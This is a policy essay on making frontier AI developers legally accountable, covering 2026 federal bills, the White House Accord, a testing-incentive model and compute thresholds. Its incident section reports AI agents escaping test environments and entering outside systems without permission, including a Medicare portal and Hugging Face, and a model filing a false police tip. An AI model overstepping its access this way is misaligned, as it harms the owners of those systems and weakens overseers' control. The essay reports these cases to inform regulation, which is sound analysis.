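# Legal accountability for developers of the most powerful AI models: whether to require it, and how to do so while the industry grows

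## What is being demanded, by whom, and which bills exist

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer questions in most fields and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Only a few companies train them, and *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the American ones. By early December 2026, some states had passed laws setting safety duties for these companies, but Congress had not. The federal government relied on voluntary commitments and intervened case by case. Legal accountability would create enforceable duties that either replace these arrangements or set a minimum beneath them.

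Calls for such duties intensified in the last week of November 2026. On November 24, the news site Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their companies' most powerful models could not be safely released. The next day, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) gathered reactions from three Democratic senators and Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with them.

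The four asked for different things. Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now", and pointed to the protections governments built around nuclear weapons. Brian Schatz of Hawaii objected mainly to delay, calling it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress had to act, but didn't name a measure. Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development.

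The difference between Kelly's and Sanders's demands matters more to anyone drafting a law than the alarm they share. A statute could give Kelly the examiners he wants without taking any existing product off the market or stopping any training run. Sanders's pause would stop the work regardless of what an examiner found. Many legislators could vote for examiners and against a pause, and most of the bills now in Congress are much closer to what Kelly wants.

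The Axios reporting behind the demands drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies, but they mostly described what colleagues feared, and they disagreed with one another. Some thought the control problem was technical and fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Mills notes that both companies have acknowledged safety challenges and signaled some willingness to slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. The argument in Washington is therefore less about whether to have rules than about how strict they should be.

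### The basic terms

A statute covering the most capable models of their time needs a threshold that a company can tell it has crossed, usually the amount of computation used in training. In the official summary of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification. A frontier developer is any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or begun to train such a model.

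If a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, together they perform 10^19 a second. At that rate, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days without a break, so a university department will not reach it by accident.

Every bill also uses the term catastrophic risk. The July bill's text, published by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help in making or releasing a biological or nuclear weapon. A model that breaks into one company's network and costs it a few million dollars has not caused a catastrophe under this definition, though the same behavior may be good evidence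 that a catastrophe is possible. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares an earlier House draft with the state laws, found that the draft had no single-incident condition, so many smaller harms could in principle have added up to meet the threshold.

People use "accountability" even more loosely, to mean at least four different legal duties. Treating these duties as one causes a lot of confusion about the bills.

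A developer may have to publish a safety framework, which is its written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents such as the theft of a model. The company still decides what is safe enough, but the law punishes it for failing to make these disclosures or for making false statements.

A developer may have to let outsiders test whether its claims hold up. The testers would be either government scientists or an independent verification organization, which is a private auditor that the government licenses. Kelly asked for this kind of outside testing.

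A public authority may be able to block or withdraw a particular model after finding it dangerous. Licensing is stricter, since no model can be released until the authority approves it. Sanders's pause goes further than either because it would not depend on any finding about a particular model.

The developer may also have to pay fines to the state or damages to the people harmed. Because payment comes after the event, it is a weak remedy for harms larger than the company's assets, but the prospect of paying may change the company's behavior well before then.

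These duties depend on each other. An official who can block a model needs test results to judge whether to do so, and an auditor's bad report changes little if nobody can act on it. Most serious proposals therefore combine several of the four duties, but their sponsors differ over which ones to make binding.

### Who holds the votes

Republicans hold the White House and will control both houses of Congress until January 2027, when Democrats take over after winning both in the November midterms. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes Democrats' plans for independent testing of advanced systems, stronger consumer protection, and possibly clearer rules on when AI companies are responsible for harm. The report identified no specific bill. Schatz's complaint about waiting until next year also applies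 to his own party's timetable, whether or not he meant it to.

Even if Democrats win Congress, any AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 will almost certainly need Republican votes and President Trump's signature. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

In June, his administration was skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December, the White House's AI task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. On paper, this is similar to Kelly's independent examiners, but without a statute, there is no penalty set in advance for a company that hires a friendly auditor, or none, and no court to impose one.

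Public opinion leans toward the senators. In early December the newsletter Transformer published its own poll, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, Hashim and colleagues report. Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, a possible candidate in 2028, told Axios that voters hate the technology because they fear losing control. Voting for some kind of restriction is therefore unlikely to be unpopular. Polls are much less help to legislators in choosing between an auditor and a licensing office, because few of the people polled will have thought about that choice.

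Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. The 2026 proposals are therefore best read as drafts of bills for 2027.

### The federal proposals

The proposals are at different stages. An introduced bill has a text and usually a number, and a committee can take it up. A discussion draft also has a text, but its sponsors have not formally introduced it, as FedScoop explained when the first House draft appeared. They want comments first. An outline or framework lists what a bill would contain and leaves the wording for later. The table shows where each proposal stood on December 5, 2026, when none had become law.

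| Proposal | Chamber and sponsors | Date and stage | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Autumn 2025; bill | Make developers submit models for government testing before release |
| Great American AI Act | House: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | June 4, 2026; discussion draft | Set national AI rules and override some state laws for three years |
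| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | House: Obernolte (R), with Franklin (R), Trahan (D) and three other original cosponsors | July 23, 2026; introduced | Require disclosure, independent audits and incident reports, scaled to the developer's size |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House | July 2026; bill | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models |
| Duty-of-care draft | Senate: Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | September 2026; under negotiation | Make developers design against catastrophic risks |
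| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Rep. Casar (D) | September 2026; introduced | Outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development |
| Cantwell framework | Senate: Cantwell (D) | Public by October 9, 2026; framework | Address catastrophic risks through a comprehensive federal scheme |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House: Trahan (D) | November 19, 2026; summary first, text to follow | Create a federal regulator and evaluations, without binding safety standards |
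| SAFE AI Act | House: Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Outline November 19, 2026; discussion draft by December 4 | Put government evaluators inside companies and set safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate: Schiff (D) | December 3, 2026; introduced | License advanced models before release |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | House: Whitesides (D) | Second half of 2026; bill | Track AI systems that do AI research |
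| Hawley-Murphy liability bill | Senate: Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Proposed | Make developers answer for harm |

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that would override state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research group, he finally persuaded Trahan, who wrote that the announced hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had moved her. LawAI noted that neither seemed to have the backing of their party's leadership, but thought their draft deserved the attention it received. A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

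That June draft was broad, with research grants and prizes alongside the frontier rules. The FRONTIER Act of July kept the frontier rules and dropped most of the rest. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill's number and quotes Rep. Jay Obernolte's argument that it would give developers clear rules, protect against catastrophe and maintain American leadership. In the sponsors' release, issued by Obernolte, Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had backed the June draft so that a better bill could grow out of it. OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would bind, later endorsed it, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported.

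The Kill Switch bill, also introduced in July, would give the government authority to shut down or restrict a risky AI model. Baeza Garcia (2026) ties the bill to an autonomous hack by an OpenAI model in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. By September 16, members of both parties wanted House leaders to act faster, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

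The Senate talks involved more powerful people. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the top Democrat in the negotiations, were discussing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Rozen's sources said the draft would also give the government some power to block unsafe models, let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, and bar states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. All of this could still change. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted the national laboratories to test how useful the most powerful models are for cyberattacks and for building biological or nuclear weapons. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action in 2026 but still expected it to face difficulties.

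Cantwell then published her own framework. On the same day, a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepted that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state law. Londono considered a patchwork of state rules costly and self-defeating.

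Hashim and colleagues point out that the newest proposals, by contrast, all leave stronger state laws standing. These are the SAFE draft, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. In June, that position would have lost Trahan her Republican partner, Obernolte. It may have done so in November, since he is not formally on her revised bill, though she says they are still talking. A Republican led the July bill and another cosponsored it, whereas the three newest proposals have one Republican among them, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Her reasons could help anyone seeking more Republican support. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy praised the bill for giving companies clear rules, bringing in outside scrutiny and leaving Utah free to write its own safeguards.

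Some Republicans support strong bills. Josh Hawley of Missouri had already proposed mandatory government testing with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the program, which would be run inside the Department of Energy and be mandatory for developers above a computing threshold. Hawley also backs the liability bill with Chris Murphy. Hawley and Maloy are far from a two-thirds majority, but their bills suggest that the disagreement is partly within the Republican party.

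Two proposals concern the pace of development more than the safety of any one product. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would write Sanders's demand into law. Superintelligence here means AI well beyond human ability. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is far more modest. According to Rep. Whitesides, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, to monitor how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. It is a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing that work.

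Companies have drafted legislation as well as endorsed it. In October, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been passing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. This is a critic's reading, but it is a reason not to treat the industry's general support for regulation as support for any particular bill.

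None of this satisfies Schatz's demand for speed. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest bills, but say its biggest problem is how long it would take to come into force. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency power to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Trump signed it in January 2027, most of its rules would begin in July 2028.

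## Deciding whether company promises are enough

Given that timetable, it is reasonable to ask whether a statute is worth the wait, since the leading developers have already promised the White House that they will monitor their models and hire outside auditors. The argument for a legal duty is that companies tend to break such promises when keeping them becomes expensive, even if the people who made them were sincere.

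### Why a careful company may cut corners

A company that releases a stronger model before its rivals wins customers and investment, and testing delays that reward. If an undertested model does damage, much of it falls on people with no connection to the company, such as the owner of a network the model breaks into. The developer therefore bears the full cost of careful testing but gets only part of the benefit. Competition makes this worse, because a company that tests anyway can lose customers to one that doesn't.

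Suppose companies A and B are about to release rival models, in a market worth $10 billion in profit. Proper testing costs each company $1 billion and, in this simplified case, removes the danger completely. If both test, or neither does, they split the market evenly. If only one skips testing, it gets to market first and takes $8 billion. An untested model has a 10% chance of causing a $50 billion accident. The company would lose $20 billion of that through damages and lost business, and outsiders would bear the other $30 billion. On average, the accident risk from skipping the tests costs the company $2 billion and outsiders $3 billion.

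| Choice | A's expected profit ($bn) | B's expected profit ($bn) | Outsiders' expected loss ($bn) | Net for everyone ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| A skips, B tests | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Both skip | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

If B tests, A earns $4 billion by testing and $6 billion by skipping the tests. If B skips, A earns $1 billion by testing and $3 billion by skipping. Whatever B does, A earns $2 billion more by skipping, and B faces the same choice. So both skip, and each earns $3 billion instead of the $4 billion it would have earned if both had tested. The expected harm to outsiders then equals the two companies' combined earnings.

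Both companies would willingly promise to test, but both would gain by breaking the promise. A fine would change their choice if it raised the average cost of skipping the tests by more than $2 billion. If regulators catch only half of the companies that skip, the fine has to exceed $4 billion. Once the companies expect a fine that large for skipping, both will test, so neither will have to pay it.

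The result depends on several numbers that a critic of regulation can dispute. If the company that skipped testing to release sooner took less than $6 billion of the market, testing would be more profitable even without a law. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, came close to this argument when he said that "safety is how trust is earned", as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). A bank choosing a model may well prefer the tested one. The companies would also test if they expected to pay more than $40 billion of the $50 billion in damage themselves.

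The argument also holds only if testing reduces the danger. If it doesn't, a legal duty would cost the two companies a total of $2 billion and protect nobody. This seems to me the most serious weakness in applying the argument to AI, because methods for predicting a model's behavior are still immature.

The example also assumes that the companies compete only once. If they compete over many generations of models, and each can see what the other does, a promise may hold without a law. A company that cheats gains $2 billion in the first round. If its rival then stops testing too, the cheater loses $1 billion in every later round, and after three of those rounds it is worse off than if it had kept its promise. The promise fails if nobody can tell who skipped the tests. It also fails if a company believes the next model could decide the competition permanently. A company has some reason to believe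 this if it expects its next model to do much of the work of building the one after it.

### The case for promises

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they can take effect sooner than laws. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's agreement with six AI companies, dates from September 29, 2026, and its first deadlines fall 93 days later. Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules could not begin until about a year and a half after those deadlines.

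Companies can also revise a promise quickly. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve. Congress is much slower, and if it struggles to pass a law, it will also struggle to fix a bad one. In ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed things Congress had failed to do and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

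If a statute names a particular test, developers could have to keep running it long after researchers have found a better one, and by then the companies would have learned how to pass it. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made this point more generally in September, when he said that if Congress does something about AI, policymakers must make sure that it "actually makes sense" (White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*).

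Penalties can also discourage candor. Developers find many incidents by searching records of what their models did during testing. A company that expects a fine for each incident has a reason to search less thoroughly.

Companies sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. The day before the Accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". The Associated Press reported both in its account of the signing, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

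A statute can allow for immature testing methods by requiring a developer to control a danger and leaving the choice of tests to an agency or to the developer's own published plan. Companies can make promises faster than governments can pass laws, but governments don't have to choose between the two, because promises can cover the period before a law takes effect.

The Biden administration also treated company promises as a temporary measure. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". President Biden then issued an executive order on AI oversight, but President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. Three years after the first commitments, Congress still had not turned them into law. Legislators who accept promises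 as a stopgap should therefore set a date for binding rules to replace them.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

Six company leaders signed the Accord alongside Trump: Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

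The accord is about a page long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it, including the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company promised to set up. The administration's AI task force and the six companies first agreed on dates when they met on December 3. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists those dates.

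| Promise | Date | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models in training and use, and keep them out of other people's systems | Plan and timeline by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
| An internal team that checks those controls | December 31, 2026 | Whether the team can hold back a release |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
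| An independent board committee that receives the findings | Meeting by January 31, 2027, as an aim | Whether anyone outside the company sees them |

The promise to hire an outside auditor is the vaguest of the four. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep the promise with either a rigorous audit or a friendly review of a few controls that the reviewer had helped design. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter definitions, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the Accord. When the Biden administration announced its first voluntary commitments in July 2023, O'Brien and Miller similarly reported that some of them called for third-party oversight without detailing who would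 do the auditing.

A company that breaks the Accord faces no stated consequence, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Existing consumer or securities law might apply to a company that claimed to have passed an audit it never had, but hiring a weak auditor or missing the January date would probably not break any law.

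None of the four layers requires a company to tell outsiders when its model has entered their systems. The findings go to internal teams and the board. The task force tried to fill this gap in October, after a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model being tested had submitted visa applications. The task force told companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described this instruction as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

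The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", and one of them is to build a system through which companies can report problems early. But the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its 120 days end on February 12, 2027. Until the government sets a penalty for late reporting, a company that reports late risks the administration's displeasure. That may strongly deter a company that depends on the administration's goodwill, but legislators can't predict how strong the deterrent will be or which companies it will affect.

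### How companies handled the 2026 incidents

The incidents behind that warning mostly involved AI agents, models that work through tasks on their own using software and websites. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission during security tests. Meta disclosed its own incident in August, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its models had also entered real companies' systems. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

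The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. An OpenAI model researching health costs entered a Medicare statistics service on June 18. OpenAI found out in mid-August, while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face break-in, and told the Australian agency on September 10. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) compiles these dates and counts 84 days from entry to notice. The public learned of it on September 24, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

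The damage appears to have been small. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI and the government both say there is no evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records. They disagree about whether it also wrote files to an internal server. Albanese alleged that it did, and investigators were still examining the claim in late September.

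The 84 days consist of two periods that a reporting rule would affect differently. For about eight weeks, OpenAI did not know what its model had done. For nearly four more, it knew but was still preparing a full account, and it later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A law requiring companies to report incidents within three days of discovery would have shortened the delay by about three weeks, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first eight weeks.

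Some of the later delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox, where staff read it the next day. They informed the country's signals intelligence agency four days after that, and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22. A reporting duty is much less useful if no office is ready to receive the report.

The Philadelphia case was smaller and followed a similar course. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed the case and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times, police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".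 Anthropic called the impact of the unintended actions minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point out that most of this information came from the companies. Australia learned about the Medicare entry from OpenAI. If the company had faced heavy penalties, it might have been slower to review its old records, and the entry might never have been discovered.

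I find this only partly reassuring. A company discloses only the cases it looked for, recognized and chose to publish, so outsiders can't estimate how many are missing. The dates show that voluntary disclosure was often late, but not whether it was complete. Only someone with the power to inspect the company's records could find that out.

None of these incidents came close to the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that would count as a catastrophe under the July FRONTIER Act. They are evidence of how well developers control their models and how promptly they admit to problems, but only indirect evidence of the chance of a disaster.

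### Promises that changed

A company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it wants. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organizers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision against the company, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

In the two-company example, this kind of promise costs the most to keep. When B tests alone, it earns $1 billion while A earns $6 billion, and outsiders still face half the danger they would if neither tested. One could defend Anthropic's decision on these grounds, whatever its actual reasons were, because a developer that stops alone gives up its position and may achieve little. But anyone who accepts that defense must also accept that one company's promise is a poor substitute for a rule that binds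 its competitors.

Company insiders can warn that their employer is starting to break a promise, if the employer lets them. According to Basu's account in Axios, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Ten days later, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem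 was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about confidential material. But the auditors that companies hire under the Accord will depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and the Accord does not specify what employees may tell an auditor. A statute could specify this and let someone other than the employer decide whether an employee had disclosed too much.

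### Who wants a law

At a conference in Washington on September 16, before the Accord existed, Sacks said that "the hoax is promoting this idea that humanity is going to be extinct". He also said that existing rules already hold AI companies responsible for harmful tools. Two days earlier, Trump had called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy".

The same day, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The signers, who included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, were more politically varied than those of most AI letters. They wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards and states to stay free to go further. They also wanted independent evaluators to examine models before companies use them, even internally. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what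 companies choose to disclose.

The letter describes advanced AI as a plausible threat to human existence, so Sacks and the signers disagree about the danger. They can decide whether promises are enough without settling that disagreement, because the case for a legal duty would stand even if Sacks is right about extinction. In the two-company example, the worst outcome is a $50 billion accident, not extinction, and the companies still skip the tests.

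His point about existing law is more relevant, because a company that already expected to pay for most of the harm its models caused would have much less reason to cut corners. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was less confident that anyone would pay. After the break-in at his company, he said it was "too easy" to blame the agent and conclude that "no one is responsible".

Several developers have asked for rules themselves. By mid-September, Amodei, Altman and Musk were all seeking more government oversight, and Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said businesses benefit from knowing "the rules of the road". These requests could be sincere, since each company in the two-company example earns $4 billion under a rule that neither can break and $3 billion without one. The motive could also be less flattering, since large companies can absorb costs that would put a smaller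 rival out of business. Senator Adam Schiff of California, who wants a law, warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that regulation should not "lock in monopolies".

On balance, the 2026 record supports making at least some of these promises binding, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular safety standard. The Accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps", so Congress could start with the commitments they have already accepted, define who counts as an independent auditor, and require prompt notice to anyone whose systems a model enters. The six companies would have difficulty arguing that those duties are unworkable. Schiff also argued that a law must cover "all companies, not simply those who agree".

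## Deciding which developers and models the law covers

Schiff's phrase "all companies" needs a limit, because a law covering everyone who uses AI would apply to dental practices and school districts. The federal bills impose their duties on companies that train models. The law firm McGuireWoods concluded in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft's frontier rules would not apply to most companies that only use AI in their daily operations.

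Legislators still have to decide which developers to cover. Ideally, the law would cover those whose models could cause a catastrophe, but nobody can measure that risk directly, so the law has to use a proxy for it.

### What a law can measure

Most laws start with training computation because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Duties can therefore apply from the first day of a training run. But a model trained with little computation can still be dangerous. The federal bills also cover only general-purpose models. A model trained only on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen, but these bills would not cover it, however much computation it used.

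A revenue threshold is easy to check and exempts small companies. Revenue indicates which developers can afford to comply, but it provides almost no information about their models. A laboratory funded by investors rather than sales can build the same system as a company with millions of customers.

A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but such spending is harder to audit because a conglomerate has to decide which salaries and chips count as AI. The July FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation as well as training, so a company just under the $1 billion threshold could cross it by testing its models more thoroughly. Lawmakers could easily remove this disincentive to test by excluding security and evaluation spending.

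Measured capability is the criterion closest to what legislators care about, but a developer can't know before training whether its model will qualify. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out the model's abilities, so a company that wants to stay outside the law has a reason not to try very hard.

An agency could instead designate models or companies one at a time. It could then cover a small model that was unexpectedly good at hacking, provided it knew the model existed. But designation also lets officials burden one company and spare its rival, so a statute that uses it needs written criteria and a right of appeal.

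A law can combine these tests by starting with training computation and letting other evidence about the model override it. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users.

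### The thresholds in the laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum found that these laws define a frontier model and a large developer largely as the June draft does. The EU's training-compute threshold is one-tenth of the American one.

| Law or bill | Training computation | Developers covered | Heavier duties for | Who can change the numbers |
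|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Over 10^26 | Any size | Over $500 million annual revenue | Legislatures; California's law also requires recommended updates |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue in the previous year | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Congress, with yearly agency recommendations from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Over 10^26 | Any size | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Commerce Department, upward only |
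| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Any size | No revenue test | European Commission, in either direction |

Under the June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a company with $50 million or less in revenue is not a frontier developer, whatever it has trained. This floor is easy to overlook because the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only the $500 million threshold.

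The July bill has errors that its sponsors should fix. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a multiplication sign between the 10 and the 26, while the sponsors' summary has 10^26 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill also numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter. A court could probably work out what Congress meant, but a company could use these errors to dispute whether the law covers it.

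The comparison by Hashim and colleagues describes the duties in the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act but does not give their coverage thresholds. Legislators weighing these three should read their definitions first, because a strict duty that binds two companies may achieve less than a milder one that binds ten.

### Estimating training computation

Outsiders usually estimate the computation behind a model with a short formula:

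training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these active parameters. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per active parameter.

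Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 20% over the American threshold. Training the same model on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold.

The formula describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve their models in ways the formula does not cover.

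Reinforcement learning is the largest of these for many recent models. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six more. If a developer trains the trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, that takes 9 × 10^25 operations. If the model then generates and learns from 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts, that adds 8 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25. The total of 1.02 × 10^26 is over the 10^26 threshold, though the formula applied to the original training data alone would put the model 10% under.

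Both House bills count reinforcement learning, so the model should qualify. However, neither definition specifies whether generating the attempts counts as training, which one sentence in the statute would settle. If only the learning counts, the second stage adds 9 × 10^24, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, which is under the threshold.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. Training a student with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold. The teacher may have needed ten times as much, but the bills count only the computation used to train the student. If the same company made both, it is still a frontier developer because of the teacher, but the student is not a frontier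 model. If a rival made the student from the teacher's public outputs, the rival may have no duties under the bills. A statute could count the teacher's computation toward the student's total, but it would then need a rule for students that learn only a little from a teacher.

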